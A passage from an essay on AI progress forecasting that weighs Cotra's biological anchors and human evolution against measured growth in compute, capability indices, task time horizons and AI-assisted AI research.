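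Effective compute would have grown about 2,000-fold in six years at Cotra's rate and 1.5-million-fold at Epoch's. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, so at Epoch's rate the largest training runs of 2026 should be equivalent to about 10^29 operations with the methods of 2020. Today's systems would then have learned everything they can do with about 20,000 times less compute than the genome estimate and nearly a trillion times less than the evolution estimate.

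Critics disagree about what this means for Cotra's method. Her original forecast centred on the 2050s, but Astral Codex Ten reports that a later version of her model gives a date of around 2030 with Epoch's growth rates, and concludes that the method was mostly sound. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computation a human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can settle that question until someone builds such an AI and measures the computation it uses. Many of her estimates mattered much less than the growth rates, because a tenfold error in the computation required changes the date by only about a year when effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year.

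### Whether gains needed exponentially more hardware

So far, AI capabilities have grown linearly while the inputs have grown exponentially, which is the pattern Thorstad describes. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Each 15-point gain has come with roughly 3.6 times as much computation and algorithms about three times as efficient.

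The same systems look different when measured by their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from the AI testing organisation METR, reports that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, a roughly 17-fold increase each year. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that a system completes 80% of the time, a roughly sevenfold increase each year. Effective compute grew at a rate between these two, so time horizons have grown very roughly in proportion to it. As with brain volume, whether returns seem to be falling depends on the choice of scale.

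Training computation grows 3.6-fold in a year, which is about the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain volume. Few people would say that a year of AI progress has matched the step from ape to human. Training computation differs from brain size because it also depends on how much data a system learns from. Still, the comparison suggests that hardware alone has improved AI less than it must have improved our ancestors' minds if brain size explains most of the human mind.

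### Whether progress slowed near human level or came in jumps

Neither measure shows a slowdown as AI systems approach human ability. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model a score of 167, about 17 points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier. METR's horizons passed a full working day in early 2026. METR warns that its tests are unreliable beyond 16 hours, so a later slowdown in horizons could go unnoticed.

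"Human level" is a poor marker because AI abilities are so uneven. Shulman and Bostrom noted in 2012 that software already beat people in many fields, and that no system was likely to match them evenly across all fields unless it closely copied a human brain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems can often complete very large software projects when the results are easy to check, but they do less well on other work of the same length. AI passes different people at different skills in different years, so there is no single date around which to look for a slowdown.

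AI has also gained its skills in a very different order from evolution. Cotra's method implied that the systems of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. That year GPT-3 could write fluent English, which no mouse or ape can do. In the same report, Cotra listed tying knots and folding among the factory jobs that had been difficult for robots. In Yudkowsky's terms, engineers had made some of the icing without baking the cake. They could do this because GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, the product of a culture that took our ancestors hundreds of thousands of years to build.

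This weakens the comparison with *Homo erectus*, since AI development has had no similar stage. It also suggests a difficulty past the human level that could not have been inferred from evolution. A system that learns by imitating people may improve more slowly once it has learned what they know. Developers can avoid this where a computer can check the answers, which may be why progress on checkable tasks has been so fast.

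Overall progress has been fairly smooth, as Christiano predicted. Astral Codex Ten finds only two clear changes of pace, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. But scores on individual tests have sometimes jumped. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, went from about 2% to about 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024.

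Steady improvement on a capability index can produce sudden changes in what a system is useful for. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds on 37% of attempts. At 99.9%, it succeeds on 90%. Yudkowsky thinks our ancestors went through a sudden change of this kind.

### How far AI speeds up AI research

AI developers now get help from the minds they build, which natural selection never did. Partly for this reason, Redwood Research expected AI progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch's index has risen by about 16 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than its earlier trend, so any speed-up from this help was small or offset a slowdown from other causes.

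Direct measurements are poor. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings. Thorstad's reasoning about bottlenecks shows how little that share might mean. If the AI did its 26% instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, the whole would speed up by a factor of

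1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

The true figure could be higher, because people also use AI in the work they lead, or much lower, if the AI's share needs a lot of checking. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

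### Which evidence should count for more

The record of AI itself should count for far more than human evolution in predicting the next few years of AI progress, because it contains many systems, with measured inputs and repeated tests. Human evolution is a single case, and nobody knows how strong the selection was or how much intelligence each change added. Forecasters have also moved toward using AI's own record. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original AI Futures model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute automating coding would take.

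The AI record supports Yudkowsky's expectation that engineers would not stall just short of the human level. It gives much less support to his reason, since engineers didn't make their progress by building an ape's mind and adding to it. Neither evolution nor AI research has produced a mind far beyond ours, so neither is strong evidence about how hard it would be to build one.

Human evolution still provides evidence about efficiency that the history of AI cannot. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations by the age of 32. If the computation used in training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest runs now use about 200 times as many operations as that. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person would read in 100 lifetimes. People learn from far less, so there must be much more efficient ways to learn than the ones developers used for GPT-3,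 even if nobody knows how hard they are to find.
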